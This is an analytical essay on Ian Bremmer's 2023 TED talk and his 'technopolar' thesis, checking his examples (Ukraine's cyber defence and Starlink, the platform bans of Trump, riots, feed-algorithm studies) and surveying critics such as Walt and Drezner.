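# Ian Bremmer's 2023 TED talk on technology companies as the next global superpower

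## What does the talk argue, and where did the argument come from?

In April 2023 the American political scientist Ian Bremmer gave a talk called *The next global superpower isn't who you think* at TED2023, TED's main conference that year. He argued that no single country now leads the world, that power has divided among several overlapping "orders", and that technology companies rather than governments run the newest of them. The talk appeared on YouTube on 14 June 2023.

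In 1998, Bremmer founded Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy in New York. The firm launched its media company, GZERO Media, in 2017. Both have published versions of the argument, before and after the talk, and some make bolder claims than he did on stage.

### A leaderless world

In international relations, polarity is the number of states that hold dominant power. A unipolar world has one such state, a bipolar world has two, and a multipolar world has several. Bremmer opened by saying that people over 45 grew up in a bipolar world, with the United States in charge on one side of the Berlin Wall and the Soviet Union on the other. People under 45 grew up with the United States as the only superpower. Things became more complicated about 15 years before the talk, he said, as the United States lost interest in policing the world, designing its trade rules and promoting its own values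 abroad. Other countries, meanwhile, became strong enough to ignore rules they disliked and sometimes to write new ones.

Bremmer calls the result G-Zero, a world in which no country or group of countries is able and willing to lead. The name is a play on the G7 and G20 groups of leading economies. Eurasia Group used the term in its 2011 report on the year's top risks, and Bremmer put it in the subtitle of his 2012 book, *Every Nation for Itself*. In the talk, he described a leaderless world without using the term.

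He gave three causes. Western institutions never took in Russia, a former great power in serious decline and angry about it. US-led institutions did take in China, on the presumption that wealth would make the Chinese more like Americans. It didn't, and Washington is uncomfortable with that. And tens of millions of people in the United States and other wealthy democracies came to feel that globalisation had left them behind, and to see their own governments as less legitimate. Bremmer said these causes produce over 90 per cent of the geopolitical conflict in the headlines. He offered no basis for the figure, and probably meant it as emphasis. None of the causes involves technology. By his account, conflicts between and within states created the gap in leadership before any company began to fill it.

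### Three orders in place of one

Bremmer expects three separate orders to fill that gap, rather than one or two countries. The orders overlap a little, and each has its own distribution of power.

The security order is unipolar because only the United States can send soldiers, sailors and equipment to every part of the world. China's military is growing only in Asia, which makes America's Asian allies depend more on the United States. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has had the same effect on its European allies. Russia had lost over 200,000 troops by Bremmer's count, and sanctions would make rebuilding very hard. Several countries have nuclear weapons, but using them would still be suicidal. Bremmer expected this order to hold for another decade.

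The economic order is multipolar, because military strength does not let Washington dictate commercial terms. The United States and China depend on each other too much for either to control the other, and Bremmer pointed out that trade between them was at a record high. The European Union has the largest common market, so outsiders must follow its rules to do profitable business there. India is rising, and Japan still matters. Many countries want both American military protection and access to the Chinese market, so Bremmer said that Washington and Beijing can't very well have a cold war if nobody else is prepared to fight it.

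These two orders are in tension. The US government uses its position in security to draw other economies towards it. Bremmer already saw this happening in semiconductors and critical minerals, and thought it might soon happen with TikTok. The Chinese government uses its commercial influence to win diplomatic support. Everyone else tries to stop either order from dominating the other, and Bremmer expected them mostly to succeed.

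The third is the digital order, his name for the domain of online life and digital infrastructure where companies set the rules. He said it was coming soon and was more important than the other two. He cited recent events as evidence: technology companies had helped Ukraine resist Russian cyberattacks and keep its leaders in touch with their troops, platforms had been able to decide whether Donald Trump could reach hundreds of millions of people, and social media had played a part in riots in Washington, Ottawa and Brazil. He also said that people used to explain who they were by nature and nurture, and now have to add the algorithm, the software that selects what each user sees.

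Bremmer treated all his examples as power held by technology companies, though they differ in kind. Keeping a government online in wartime is a service, while closing a politician's account is a ruling. Spreading a conspiracy theory may be neither, since it can happen without anybody at the company intending it. He also counted states when he described the security and economic orders, but companies when he described the digital order. He didn't say how many companies matter or whether the digital order is unipolar, bipolar or multipolar.

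### Three futures

Bremmer said that what the companies do with this power will depend on "who they want to be when they grow up". He described three outcomes and gave a condition for each.

If the US and Chinese governments exert much more power over the digital world, and the companies in each country align with their own government, the result is a technology cold war that splits the digital order in two. If the companies keep their worldwide business models, and the digital and physical worlds continue to compete, the result is a new globalisation that Bremmer called a digital global order. If the digital order becomes increasingly dominant while governments lose their capacity to govern, the result is a technopolar order, in which technology companies are the leading actors on the world stage "in every way". Bremmer said governments had already begun to erode in this way, but made no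 similar comment about the conditions for the other two orders.

A technology cold war requires both governments and companies to act, while a digital global order mostly requires companies to carry on as they are. The technopolar order requires only that two trends continue, with no decision by anyone in particular. The line about growing up suggests that company leaders will choose among the futures, so it fits the technopolar order least well.

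The idea of a technology cold war is also somewhat at odds with Bremmer's claim a few minutes earlier that economic interdependence makes a general cold war unworkable. Semiconductors belong to both the economy and the digital world, and he had just named them as an area where Washington was drawing other countries to its side. He did not explain why interdependence would restrain governments in the economic order but not in the digital one.

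### How much of the talk concerns AI

The digital order takes up somewhat under half of the talk, and the words "artificial intelligence" occur only once, in a question near the end.

Bremmer had already told the audience not to expect good news. He said that these technologies have no pause button, and that more than 100 people alive have the knowledge and technology to create a new smallpox virus. He had no answers, but he had questions for the people who lead technology companies. He asked whether they will act accountably as they release powerful new AI, what they will do with the unprecedented amount of data they collect on people and the environment, and whether they will keep the advertising models that, in his words, turn "citizens into products" and drive hate and misinformation. He said the advertising question should worry people most at that moment. He closed by saying that the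 United States was the principal exporter of democracy in 1989, though often hypocritically, and is now the principal exporter of tools that destroy democracy. He asked whether the people who make those tools are comfortable with that.

Bremmer asked only one question about AI, whether companies will release it accountably, and he did not say what an unaccountable release might lead to. Apart from a passage on cyber defence and communications in Ukraine, nearly everything else he said about the digital order concerns social media, the data companies gather, and the advertising that pays for it.

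In a video for GZERO Media when the talk came out, Bremmer said the regulation he most wanted was a ban on distributing "AI algorithms" to children. He also complained that companies test such systems on the public in real time, which nobody would do with a vaccine. He expected huge gains from AI in healthcare, agriculture, energy and science. But the harm he described was still that of social media feeds, with companies comparing versions of a product to see which is more addictive. He did not yet treat general-purpose AI models, or the firms that train them, as a separate subject.

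### The superpower in the title

Bremmer says in the talk that "we don't have superpowers anymore," so the title's reference to the next superpower is odd. He considers two possibilities, an American comeback and a Chinese century, and concludes that neither is right.

*Who runs the world?*, the June 2023 written adaptation of the talk, gives the definition Bremmer was using: a superpower is a country that exerts global power in every domain. He says outright that neither the United States nor China meets that standard, which he had not quite said on stage. A few paragraphs later, however, he calls the United States the world's sole "security superpower", so with an adjective in front, the word means dominance in one domain. Technology companies are superpowers in this narrower sense, in the digital domain.

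Taken literally, the title is a stronger claim than that, and it would be true in only one of the three outcomes, the technopolar order. There the companies' dominance would spread from the digital domain to the others, and they would meet the full definition of a superpower except that they aren't countries. In a technology cold war or a digital global order, there would still be no country or company that was a superpower in the full sense. The title also refers to a single superpower, but Bremmer means a number of firms that compete fiercely with one another.

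### The essay of 2021

Bremmer had made much of the case eighteen months earlier, in "The Technopolar Moment: How Digital Powers Will Reshape the Global Order", an essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. He told Brancaccio, Conlon and Shin (2021), in *Are tech companies influencing politics more than governments?*, an interview for the radio programme Marketplace, that the idea came to him after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In his view, the US government was unable and unwilling to respond, but companies did. Axios' *Treating tech giants as nation-states* (2021) lists the steps that Bremmer cited: Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts, Amazon, Apple and Google in effect forced the social network Parler offline, and payment firms such as PayPal and Stripe suspended accounts with ties to the attack. Bremmer was startled that the people making these decisions answered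 to shareholders, if to anyone, and had no obligations to American citizens, though he did not dispute that the decisions might have been responsible.

From this he drew a claim about sovereignty, the final authority to make and enforce rules in a domain. On the usual account, states have claimed it over territory since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. Bremmer wrote in the essay that the biggest technology companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, a realm beyond the reach of regulators, and that it was time to think of them as similar to states. In a blunter speech that December, he said that companies have final authority in the digital world, just as governments make the laws of the physical one, according to GZERO Media's *The next great game* (2021). They establish it by defining the space and its boundaries, writing the algorithms that control what happens inside,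 and setting the terms and conditions that determine who may enter.

Bremmer distinguishes technology companies from the large companies that pressured governments in the past. In a video that accompanied the essay, he said he had never thought of oil companies or banks as geopolitical actors, because they operate in physical space, inside the territory of some government that regulates them or fails to. In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, Bremmer (2021) argued that technology companies build the space they operate in, own the data in it and decide what to do with that data. He rejected the comparison of Facebook with the tobacco industry on similar grounds in the Marketplace interview. A new vaccine goes through an approval process, he said, but no public body would even know when a company had switched to a new algorithm.

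The essay's second reason is that technology companies increasingly supply the full range of digital and real-world products that a modern society needs to run. Democracy Digest's *A ‘Technopolar Moment’?* quotes both reasons. In China, Alibaba and Tencent dominate payments, social media, video streaming, online shopping and logistics. Bremmer's example for the United States was the 2020 Russian hack of government agencies. He credited Microsoft, not the National Security Agency, with discovering it first, but the security firm FireEye, also a private company, found it before Microsoft did.

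Both reasons have some force, but they support different conclusions. Owning a space and writing its rules looks like authority, while supplying what a government needs looks more like leverage, which arms makers and railway companies also had. The historical contrast is even weaker. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, his newsletter summary of the essay, Bremmer concedes that the East India Company wielded tremendous influence, but says that it worked through governments that stayed "at least nominally" in charge. "Nominally" is a large qualification, since the company kept its own army and taxed Bengal.

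Bremmer makes his most important qualification to the idea in the same newsletter. He wrote that corporations exist because states create them in law, and that their servers, data centres, money and staff sit in territories that states control, so states have ways to rein them in. He left open whether states are able and willing to do so, but thought it was too soon to mourn the nation state. If a government can overrule a company but chooses not to, the company does not strictly have final authority, and "a form of sovereignty" means something looser than it did in the December speech. The TED talk never uses the word "sovereignty". It says instead that companies "run" the digital order, which is easier to defend.

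### Three types of company

The essay also explained why companies might behave differently from one another, which the talk left out. Bremmer observed that political scientists sort governments into democracies, autocracies and hybrids but have no such categories for technology firms. He proposed three, based on how a company relates to the state. Globalists seek markets everywhere and want governments to leave them alone. National champions align themselves with a government. Techno-utopians have leaders who expect technology to replace the state. In the October 2021 video, he also described what would follow if each type prevailed, and his answers are recognisably the three futures in the talk.

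| Company type | Examples in the 2021 video | What follows if the type prevails | Future in the talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globalists | Apple, Tencent | Global business models survive; Europe gains weight as a maker of rules | Digital global order |
| National champions | Huawei, Microsoft, Amazon to a degree | Companies line up with Washington or Beijing; other countries must pick a side | Technology cold war |
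| Techno-utopians | Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; some projects of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg | Governments do less; corporations write the social contract, or nobody does | Technopolar order |

The match is loosest in the last row. Bremmer said in 2021 that the consequences of a techno-utopian victory were hard to foresee because they depended on what the techno-utopians won. If cryptocurrency displaced the dollar, central banks would matter less and the United States would decline. If people moved much of their lives into virtual worlds that no government ruled, federal power would erode and inequality would grow. The talk's technopolar order is more general, and Bremmer did not tie it to any particular kind of founder.

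Companies also don't stay in one category. According to the blog post *This year puts Bremmer on Tech companies and geopolitics in a different light* (2022), the essay's examples of globalists were Apple, Facebook and Google. In the video, Google leaned "a little bit" towards the national champions, and Facebook's founder was among the techno-utopians. Bremmer allowed for this by writing of three forces acting on companies, which, like countries, are hard to classify neatly. But it means that nobody can predict the future from a list of firms. Bremmer revised the scheme in 2025, in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs big tech is the wrong question*, after several of his techno-utopians had gone into politics.

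The meaning of "technopolar" also changed. In 2021 it described the present, in which companies had become geopolitical actors alongside states. Eurasia Group used it in that sense when it ranked a "technopolar world" second among its top risks for 2022, and its *Technopolar world* (2022) describes that world as new but already in existence. In the talk the word meant something much more extreme, one of three possible futures, in which companies are dominant everywhere. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023), a brief from August of that year, then defined the term as an emerging order in which the largest companies "rival" states as the primary players. Evidence that companies rival states is much easier to find than evidence that they dominate them.

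### What the written version adds

*Who runs the world?*, the adaptation Bremmer published with the release of the talk, follows the same argument, often in the same words. It restores the term G-Zero and explains it as the product of a "geopolitical recession", a period when the world's institutions no longer match the underlying balance of power. Bremmer writes that such recessions end because power vacuums fill.

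The written version, published two months after the talk, describes the futures in more detail. In a technology cold war, other countries would have to choose sides, and globalisation would fragment further than it has in decades. In a digital global order, the companies would remain "sovereign in the digital space", competing with each other for profit and with governments for geopolitical power. This repeats the 2021 claim, which the talk left out. A technopolar order would be "post-Westphalian", the end of a system built on territorial states.

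Bremmer finds all three outcomes wholly plausible, and by June 2023 he had not declared a favourite. He had offered more of a forecast in his 2021 essay. Joel Mathis, in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, thought Bremmer really expected a fairly mundane result, with technology companies ending up as players in the rivalry between the United States and China.

AI also has a larger role in the written version. Bremmer replaces the questions about data and advertising with a list of what the outcome depends on, which is how AI changes existing power structures, whether governments are able and willing to regulate technology companies, and, "most critically", how the leaders of those companies decide to use their power.

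## Do the talk's examples show that companies hold sovereign power?

Bremmer has written that companies are sovereign in the digital order, which is a stronger claim than any he made on stage. An example supports the written claim only if a company made the decision and no government could have overruled it. Bremmer also said that most of his examples had large consequences, the largest being the survival of the Ukrainian government, and those consequences need checking too.

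### Microsoft and the cyberattacks on Ukraine

Bremmer's account of Ukraine joins two services that different companies provided: protection against cyberattack and satellite internet.

Microsoft did the best-documented work to protect Ukraine's networks and data. Hours before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, its researchers found new data-wiping software aimed at Ukrainian networks and issued a defence against it within about three hours. Microsoft and other firms, including Amazon, also copied government data to data centres abroad. According to Microsoft's report *Defending Ukraine* (2022), Ukrainian law had kept that data out of commercial clouds until just before the war, and an early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre. Microsoft gave its help free and valued it at more than $400 million up to the end of 2023.

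A company chose to help, but the Ukrainian parliament had to change the law before the data could move. The US government could have forbidden an American firm to do any of this. But it wanted the firm to help, and had sent its own military cyber team to Kyiv in December 2021, so the episode did not test anyone's authority. The evidence of success also comes largely from Microsoft, which sells security services. The defence did not stop every attack. About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat, which the Ukrainian military used.

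### Starlink in 2022

The replacement came from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, whose Starlink network provides internet through small dishes. Ukraine's digital minister asked Musk for the service on Twitter on 26 February 2022, and Musk switched it on the same day.

Governments paid for a good deal of Starlink, although Bremmer contrasted the companies' help with the military support that NATO countries gave. Of the 5,000 terminals that the US aid agency USAID announced in April 2022, SpaceX donated 3,667 and the agency bought the rest. That September SpaceX told the Pentagon, in a letter that CNN obtained, that it could not go on funding the service, which it estimated would cost nearly $400 million over the next 12 months. By SpaceX's own figures, governments and other donors had paid at least part of the price of about 85 per cent of the terminals. Musk soon publicly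 dropped the request, but in June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract. Poland has also paid about $50 million a year, according to its foreign minister.

Two episodes from September 2022 show what it meant to depend on Musk before that contract existed. In one, Walter Isaacson reported in a 2023 biography that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage in Crimea (Daily Asian Age, 2025, republishing a Reuters investigation). Musk replied that the coverage had never been on, and that he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it to Sevastopol for an attack on the Russian fleet, because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk added that he would have turned the service on if President Biden had ordered it, so even he left the final decision to the US government.

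The other episode, in the Kherson region, is better evidence for Bremmer. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage near the town of Beryslav during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, citing three people familiar with the order (Kyiv Independent, *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*). He feared nuclear escalation, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*. Engineers in California turned off at least a hundred terminals. The shutdown disrupted drones and artillery that relied on Starlink, as well as a plan to encircle Russian troops, according to Brovko's summary for the Ukrainian site Babel, *Reuters: Elon Musk ordered Starlink to be turned off*.

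SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate. If it is right, one businessman made a military decision in a foreign war. Panicked Ukrainian officials phoned the Pentagon during the outage and got few explanations, and Reuters could not establish whether anyone in the US government later raised the matter with Musk. Washington might have overruled him given time, but a battlefield outage does its damage within hours. The outage did not stop Ukrainian forces from taking Beryslav that November. Bremmer could not have cited the episode in April 2023, because nobody had yet reported it.

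### Starshield in 2026

The Ukrainian government and SpaceX now share control over who can use Starlink in Ukraine. Russian forces had been using the network too, and in December 2025 they began to guide drones with it on a large scale. Since February 2026, a terminal has worked in Ukraine only if it is on a "whitelist" of permitted devices. The government compiles the list and SpaceX enforces it, according to *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026). A Russian agent nevertheless registered more than 1,000 terminals.

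The larger dispute concerns Starshield, the version of Starlink that SpaceX built for governments. In mid-October 2026, Ukrainian officials said that its terminals had stopped working on drones flying faster than 160 kilometres an hour. The limit hampered strikes on Russian forces and slowed the drones that intercept Russian ones. At the time, President Trump was pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order for the limit came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official said the president had made no such request. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limit is up to the military or the president. Other sources told Axios that the administration had nothing to do with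 the limit, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026).

Even the end of the restrictions is hard to date. Trump said they were over, but Ukrainian forces were still reporting disruption on 23 October, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions not lifted in Ukraine despite Trump's claims* (2026). Ravid's *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry measured stable connections at more than 400 kilometres an hour the next day. Yet on 12 November a group of 105 members of Congress again demanded that Ukraine get its access back, according to NV's *Ukraine caucus of 105 U.S. lawmakers presses Trump, SpaceX over Starshield disruptions* (2026).

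In a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) released, three House members from Silicon Valley wrote that either a contractor had made life-and-death decisions alone or Trump had directed those decisions. A third possibility is that somebody in the White House asked for the limits and Musk agreed. The letter also cites reporting that Musk personally authorised them.

Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, disputes Musk's description of the system. In a letter to Musk, Himes (2026) wrote that the government buys the service in Ukraine under contract, and that SpaceX may not change it unilaterally just because it uses the company's commercial satellites. He asked who had ordered the changes, and said he would find it hard to support funding for other SpaceX systems until he knew. Congress could withhold that money until SpaceX meets set conditions,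 but had not done so by late November, according to Mollman (2026) in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*. The Pentagon's inspector general had already turned down a request from nine senators to investigate, calling the disruption a contractual matter for the Air Force and Space Force, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026).

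None of this looks much like company sovereignty. In the most specific accounts, the White House started the restrictions, and SpaceX's chief executive says that the government is in charge. Ukraine's government seems to agree. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*, Zelensky has said that Ukraine sought Washington's approval, and over $1 billion, to use Starlink over Russian territory. But government control is not secure if senior members of Congress cannot find out who gave an order.

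### Would Ukraine have gone offline?

In the talk, Bremmer said that without technology companies Ukraine would have been "fully offline within weeks", and that he didn't believe Zelensky would still be there. In the written version, he goes further and says that Russia would have won the war by knocking the country offline.

The claim about Zelensky can't be tested directly, but the dates count against it. He posted a video from central Kyiv on 25 February 2022 to show that he had not fled. The first Starlink terminals arrived on 28 February, when his government had already survived the most dangerous days on its ordinary networks. Those networks were hard to disable. Emile Aben of RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, found in *The Resilience of the Internet in Ukraine* (2022) that the country had many providers and exchange points, none of them dominant. A later attack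 offers a rough test. In December 2023, Russian hackers wrecked the systems of Kyivstar, the largest mobile operator, and cut off some 24 million subscribers for days, but the government and the army continued to function.

It is much safer to claim that Ukraine would have fought worse without Starlink, and perhaps lost more ground, than that the whole country would have gone offline. Ukrainian units at the front came to depend on Starlink for drones, artillery and orders, and both the Kherson outage and the 2026 speed limits hurt them.

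### Trump's accounts

Bremmer's best example of a company's decision is the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts, which is where his thesis began. By the time of the talk, however, all the main platforms had let Trump back.

| Platform | Suspension | Reinstatement | Settlement with Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | 7 January 2021 | 9 February 2023 | $25 million, January 2025 |
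| Twitter, now X | 8 January 2021 | 19 November 2022 | About $10 million, February 2025 |
| YouTube | 12 January 2021 | 17 March 2023 | $24.5 million, September 2025 |

The companies made these decisions themselves. Facebook even had its own equivalent of a court, an Oversight Board, which upheld the suspension in May 2021 but objected that it had no end date. An American court could not easily have reversed the companies' decisions either. Trump sued all three companies in July 2021, and a federal judge dismissed the case against Twitter the following May because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private firms. This comes as close to final authority as any of Bremmer's examples, although the companies had that authority because the US Constitution protected them.

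The payments are harder to reconcile with sovereignty. The companies removed Trump when he had lost an election and had two weeks left in office. They paid him nearly $60 million in total once he was president again, even though the only judge to rule in his three lawsuits had sided with the company. YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, admitted no wrongdoing. The companies most likely wanted good relations with a government that could hurt them through antitrust cases, tariffs and regulation. This explanation fits X less well, since Musk had bought it in 2022 and then spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump.

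The suspensions cut Trump's reach but did not end his political career. He announced his third campaign on 15 November 2022, while all three platforms still barred him, and won the presidency two years later.

### Three riots

Bremmer said that without social media there would have been no attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, no trucker riots in Ottawa in 2022 and no insurrection in Brasília in January 2023. (The Ottawa protest was mostly a three-week blockade.) He was claiming that the platforms were necessary for these events, which is much stronger than saying that they helped people organise.

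There is good evidence that social networks help people protest. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studies the protests that followed Russia's disputed election of 2011. The social network VK had spread sooner in some cities because its founder's fellow students happened to come from there, which let the researchers separate the network's effect from other differences between cities. A 10 per cent rise in VK users made a protest 4.6 per cent more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19 per cent. The network seems to have made it easier for people who were already angry to gather. It did not turn people against the government, whose support rose.

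That finding doesn't establish that a given riot would not have happened without social media, and crowds stormed public buildings long before Facebook. In Washington, the best-known call to protest came from the head of state, Donald Trump, who told supporters on Twitter in December 2020 that the protest on 6 January would be "wild". Governments could also act themselves. Canada used emergency powers to have banks freeze protesters' accounts. Brazil's supreme court ordered platforms to remove accounts, and in 2024 it blocked X for more than five weeks until the company complied.

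### Nature, nurture and algorithm

Bremmer's claim that algorithms now help determine identity is harder to test, but several large experiments have measured how feeds affect political attitudes. The biggest took place around the 2020 US election, when Meta let academics change the feeds of consenting users.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) tested replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months, with about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw different material, but their political polarisation did not measurably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some 23,000 users. It found no effect on eight measures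 of attitude and could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations.

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott et al., 2024) reports an experiment with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users, some of whom were paid to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. Deactivation had no significant effect on polarisation or on whether people thought the election was legitimate, which is the more relevant result for the Capitol riot. It may have lowered Trump's net vote among Facebook users by 2.6 percentage points, but that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

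Bagchi and colleagues pointed out a weakness in these results in a 2024 letter to *Science*. Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study period, so the ordinary feed carried less of it than usual. Later experiments on X did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that used a browser extension, which needed no permission from the company. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, the extension moved hostile partisan posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 users. Their feelings towards the other party shifted by a little over two points on a 100-point scale, about as much as feelings had changed nationally in three years.

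In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved to the right on some questions, but their party loyalty did not change. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Zelensky favourably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because users kept following the accounts it had led them to. That may partly explain the null results of the 2020 experiments, in which researchers mostly removed the algorithm for people who had used it for years.

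So a company's choice of algorithm can move opinions by a few points within weeks. Identity covers far more than opinions, and no experiment has followed people who grew up with these feeds. The average effect could also be small even if feeds strongly affect a few thousand people, which is enough to storm a parliament.

### TED's clarifications

TED attached three clarifications to the transcript, which the blog post *THE DIGITAL WORLD-ORDER RUN BY TECHOWNERS + SOCIAL MEDIA* (2023) reproduces. They concern side remarks and the two older orders, not the talk's examples of Ukraine, Trump and the riots.

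Bremmer said that over 100 people could create a new smallpox virus. The note explains that he was referring to an experiment to recreate horsepox, a related virus, and that nobody has recreated smallpox. It gives no source for the number. Bremmer also said that China's military is growing in Asia "though nowhere else." Another note qualifies this, saying that China is trying to build a presence in Africa, though a small one compared with America's. Chinese warships have patrolled the Gulf of Aden since 2008, according to a Belfer Center report, and China opened a base in Djibouti in 2017. His remark was wrong as worded, though America's global reach remains unmatched.

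The clarification on economic leverage changes the claim more. Bremmer had said that military dominance does not let Washington tell other countries what to do economically. The note narrows this to the claim that Washington cannot stop allies from dealing with China. Even that is too strong, because a month before the talk the Dutch government had agreed, under American pressure, to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking machines to China.

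TED added no note to the figure of over 90 per cent, and the written version gives no method for it. It says only that crises trace back to the three causes "directly or indirectly", a phrase that could cover almost any conflict.

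## How was the talk received, and what did critics answer?

Bremmer's talk drew a very large audience and very few published replies. Most of the serious criticism predates it and answers the 2021 essay.

### The audience

Bremmer's talk had 11,082,449 views on TED's website in late July 2024. The YouTube version had 11,291,955 views and 166,000 likes in early May 2025. By spring 2026 it had passed 12.5 million views, according to Sublearn, a language-learning site that offers the talk as intermediate English material. The TED and YouTube totals are so close that they may overlap, so adding them could count some views twice. View counts also don't measure agreement. Fewer than two in a hundred YouTube views led to a like, and YouTube no longer shows dislike counts.

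The Australian air force's professional education site lists Bremmer's talk for military education at all levels, with a four-point summary. The summary covers the three orders but omits the three futures and the questions to company leaders, so it reads as a description of the present rather than a warning. CoinGeek, a blockchain trade outlet, focused on the warning and wrote that most people were still far from understanding Bremmer's questions about company power, let alone answering them. The Star Tribune's *Big Tech is a growing geopolitical force* had called the essay "compelling commentary".

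### The reply that names the talk

World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World*, published in June 2023, the month TED released the talk, discusses both the talk and the essay. It rejects the idea that Washington and Beijing should worry less about each other and more about Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jack Ma. The magazine's one-line summary, in *Big tech*, calls claims that corporations will dominate the world and surpass states "overblown".

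According to the article, Bremmer argues that technology companies are becoming the dominant global powers and will soon outgrow government control. He was more careful in the talk, where he presented this as only one of three possible futures, the technopolar order. A reader could find that future far-fetched and still expect a technology cold war, another of the three. But Bremmer's title did encourage the article's stronger interpretation.

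Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, is an odd name on the list. Chinese regulators stopped the stock-market listing of his payments company, Ant, in November 2020 and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in April 2021. Bremmer himself said in October 2021 that China used to have a techno-utopian in Ma but no longer did, because it did not want that model to exist there. Ma's case is some of the best evidence for the magazine's conclusion.

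### What a state can do to a company

Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, answered the essay in *Foreign Policy* in November 2021. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces the core of his argument. Walt wrote that the number of independent states has grown steadily since 1945 because people want the security and autonomy that only self-government can give them. He argued that in an emergency they turn to the government, not to the heads of Apple or Google. Companies also owe governments their legal privileges, such as limited liability and Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from being sued over what users post. Governments control the legitimate use of force, and they can cut off a company's supplies, as the United States did when it blocked chip sales to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment.

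Bremmer disputes little of this. On law and force, Walt was attacking a position that Bremmer did not hold. Bremmer had already conceded in his newsletter on the essay that states have leverage over companies because the companies' servers, staff and money are on their territory, and in the talk he left the whole security order to the United States.

Bremmer and Walt disagree about emergencies. Bremmer's claim that Congress and the courts were "powerless to respond" to the attack on the Capitol is too strong. Congress went back to work the same night and certified the election, the House impeached Trump within a week, and prosecutors eventually charged more than 1,500 people. Ukraine is better evidence for Bremmer's view. Less than four months after Walt's column, its government responded to an invasion by asking a technology executive for help, though it asked other governments for much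 more.

The case of Huawei is harder for Bremmer to answer. Digital space runs on chips, so a government that decides who may buy them has a large say in who can build there. This weakens one possible reply, that Huawei makes physical goods while his claim of sovereignty covers digital space. He could also reply that he counts Huawei as a national champion, and the blockade does fit his technology cold war, but governments are in charge in that future.

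Joel Mathis made a related point in The Week. He wrote that governments can limit technology companies or break them up, while companies so far can't do the same to governments. He also thought Zuckerberg was unlikely to build roads, pay pensions or raise an army. Bremmer's reply, also in the newsletter, is that governments may have these powers without being able and willing to use them. Later events have supported this fairly well. In September 2025 an American judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and two months later another judge rejected the government's attempt to make Meta give up Instagram and WhatsApp. But both companies won because one branch of the state refused another's request, not because they defied the state.

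### Companies that need every government

Mathis also noted that Apple had just removed a Koran app in China at the government's request. Apple is one of Bremmer's globalists, companies that want governments to leave them alone. But selling everywhere seems to invite more government interference, because a company that depends on more markets has more governments to satisfy.

Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, applied the same reasoning to Musk in late 2022. He was responding to a *Washington Post* column by Greg Sargent, which reported that "experts" had a term for the new power of technology companies, "technopolarity". The expert it linked to was Bremmer. Drezner's reply, *“Technopolarity” Is Not a Thing*, lists the governments that Musk had to think about after buying Twitter. Musk had needed Saudi money, which led Washington to look into whether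 the purchase required a national security review. Drezner suspected that Musk's remarks about Taiwan reflected a need to stay on good terms with Beijing. The European commissioner Thierry Breton told Musk that "the bird will fly by our rules", and Musk, who usually responds to such remarks, did not reply. Drezner thought Musk was trying not to anger any government he couldn't ignore, rather than playing governments off against one another.

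Drezner also draws evidence from the rivalry between the United States and China. The Chinese government blocked the sale of TikTok to an American buyer because it would not give up the algorithm, and one insider thought it would rather see the company die. The United States went ahead with new limits on chip exports even though they hurt Apple and Intel. According to the essay itself, companies that recast themselves as national champions gain as the two countries separate, which Drezner thought sounded like ordinary great-power politics in a different venue. He accepts that technology companies have some independent effect on world politics, but calls it "bonkers" to treat them as states with increasingly unchecked influence.

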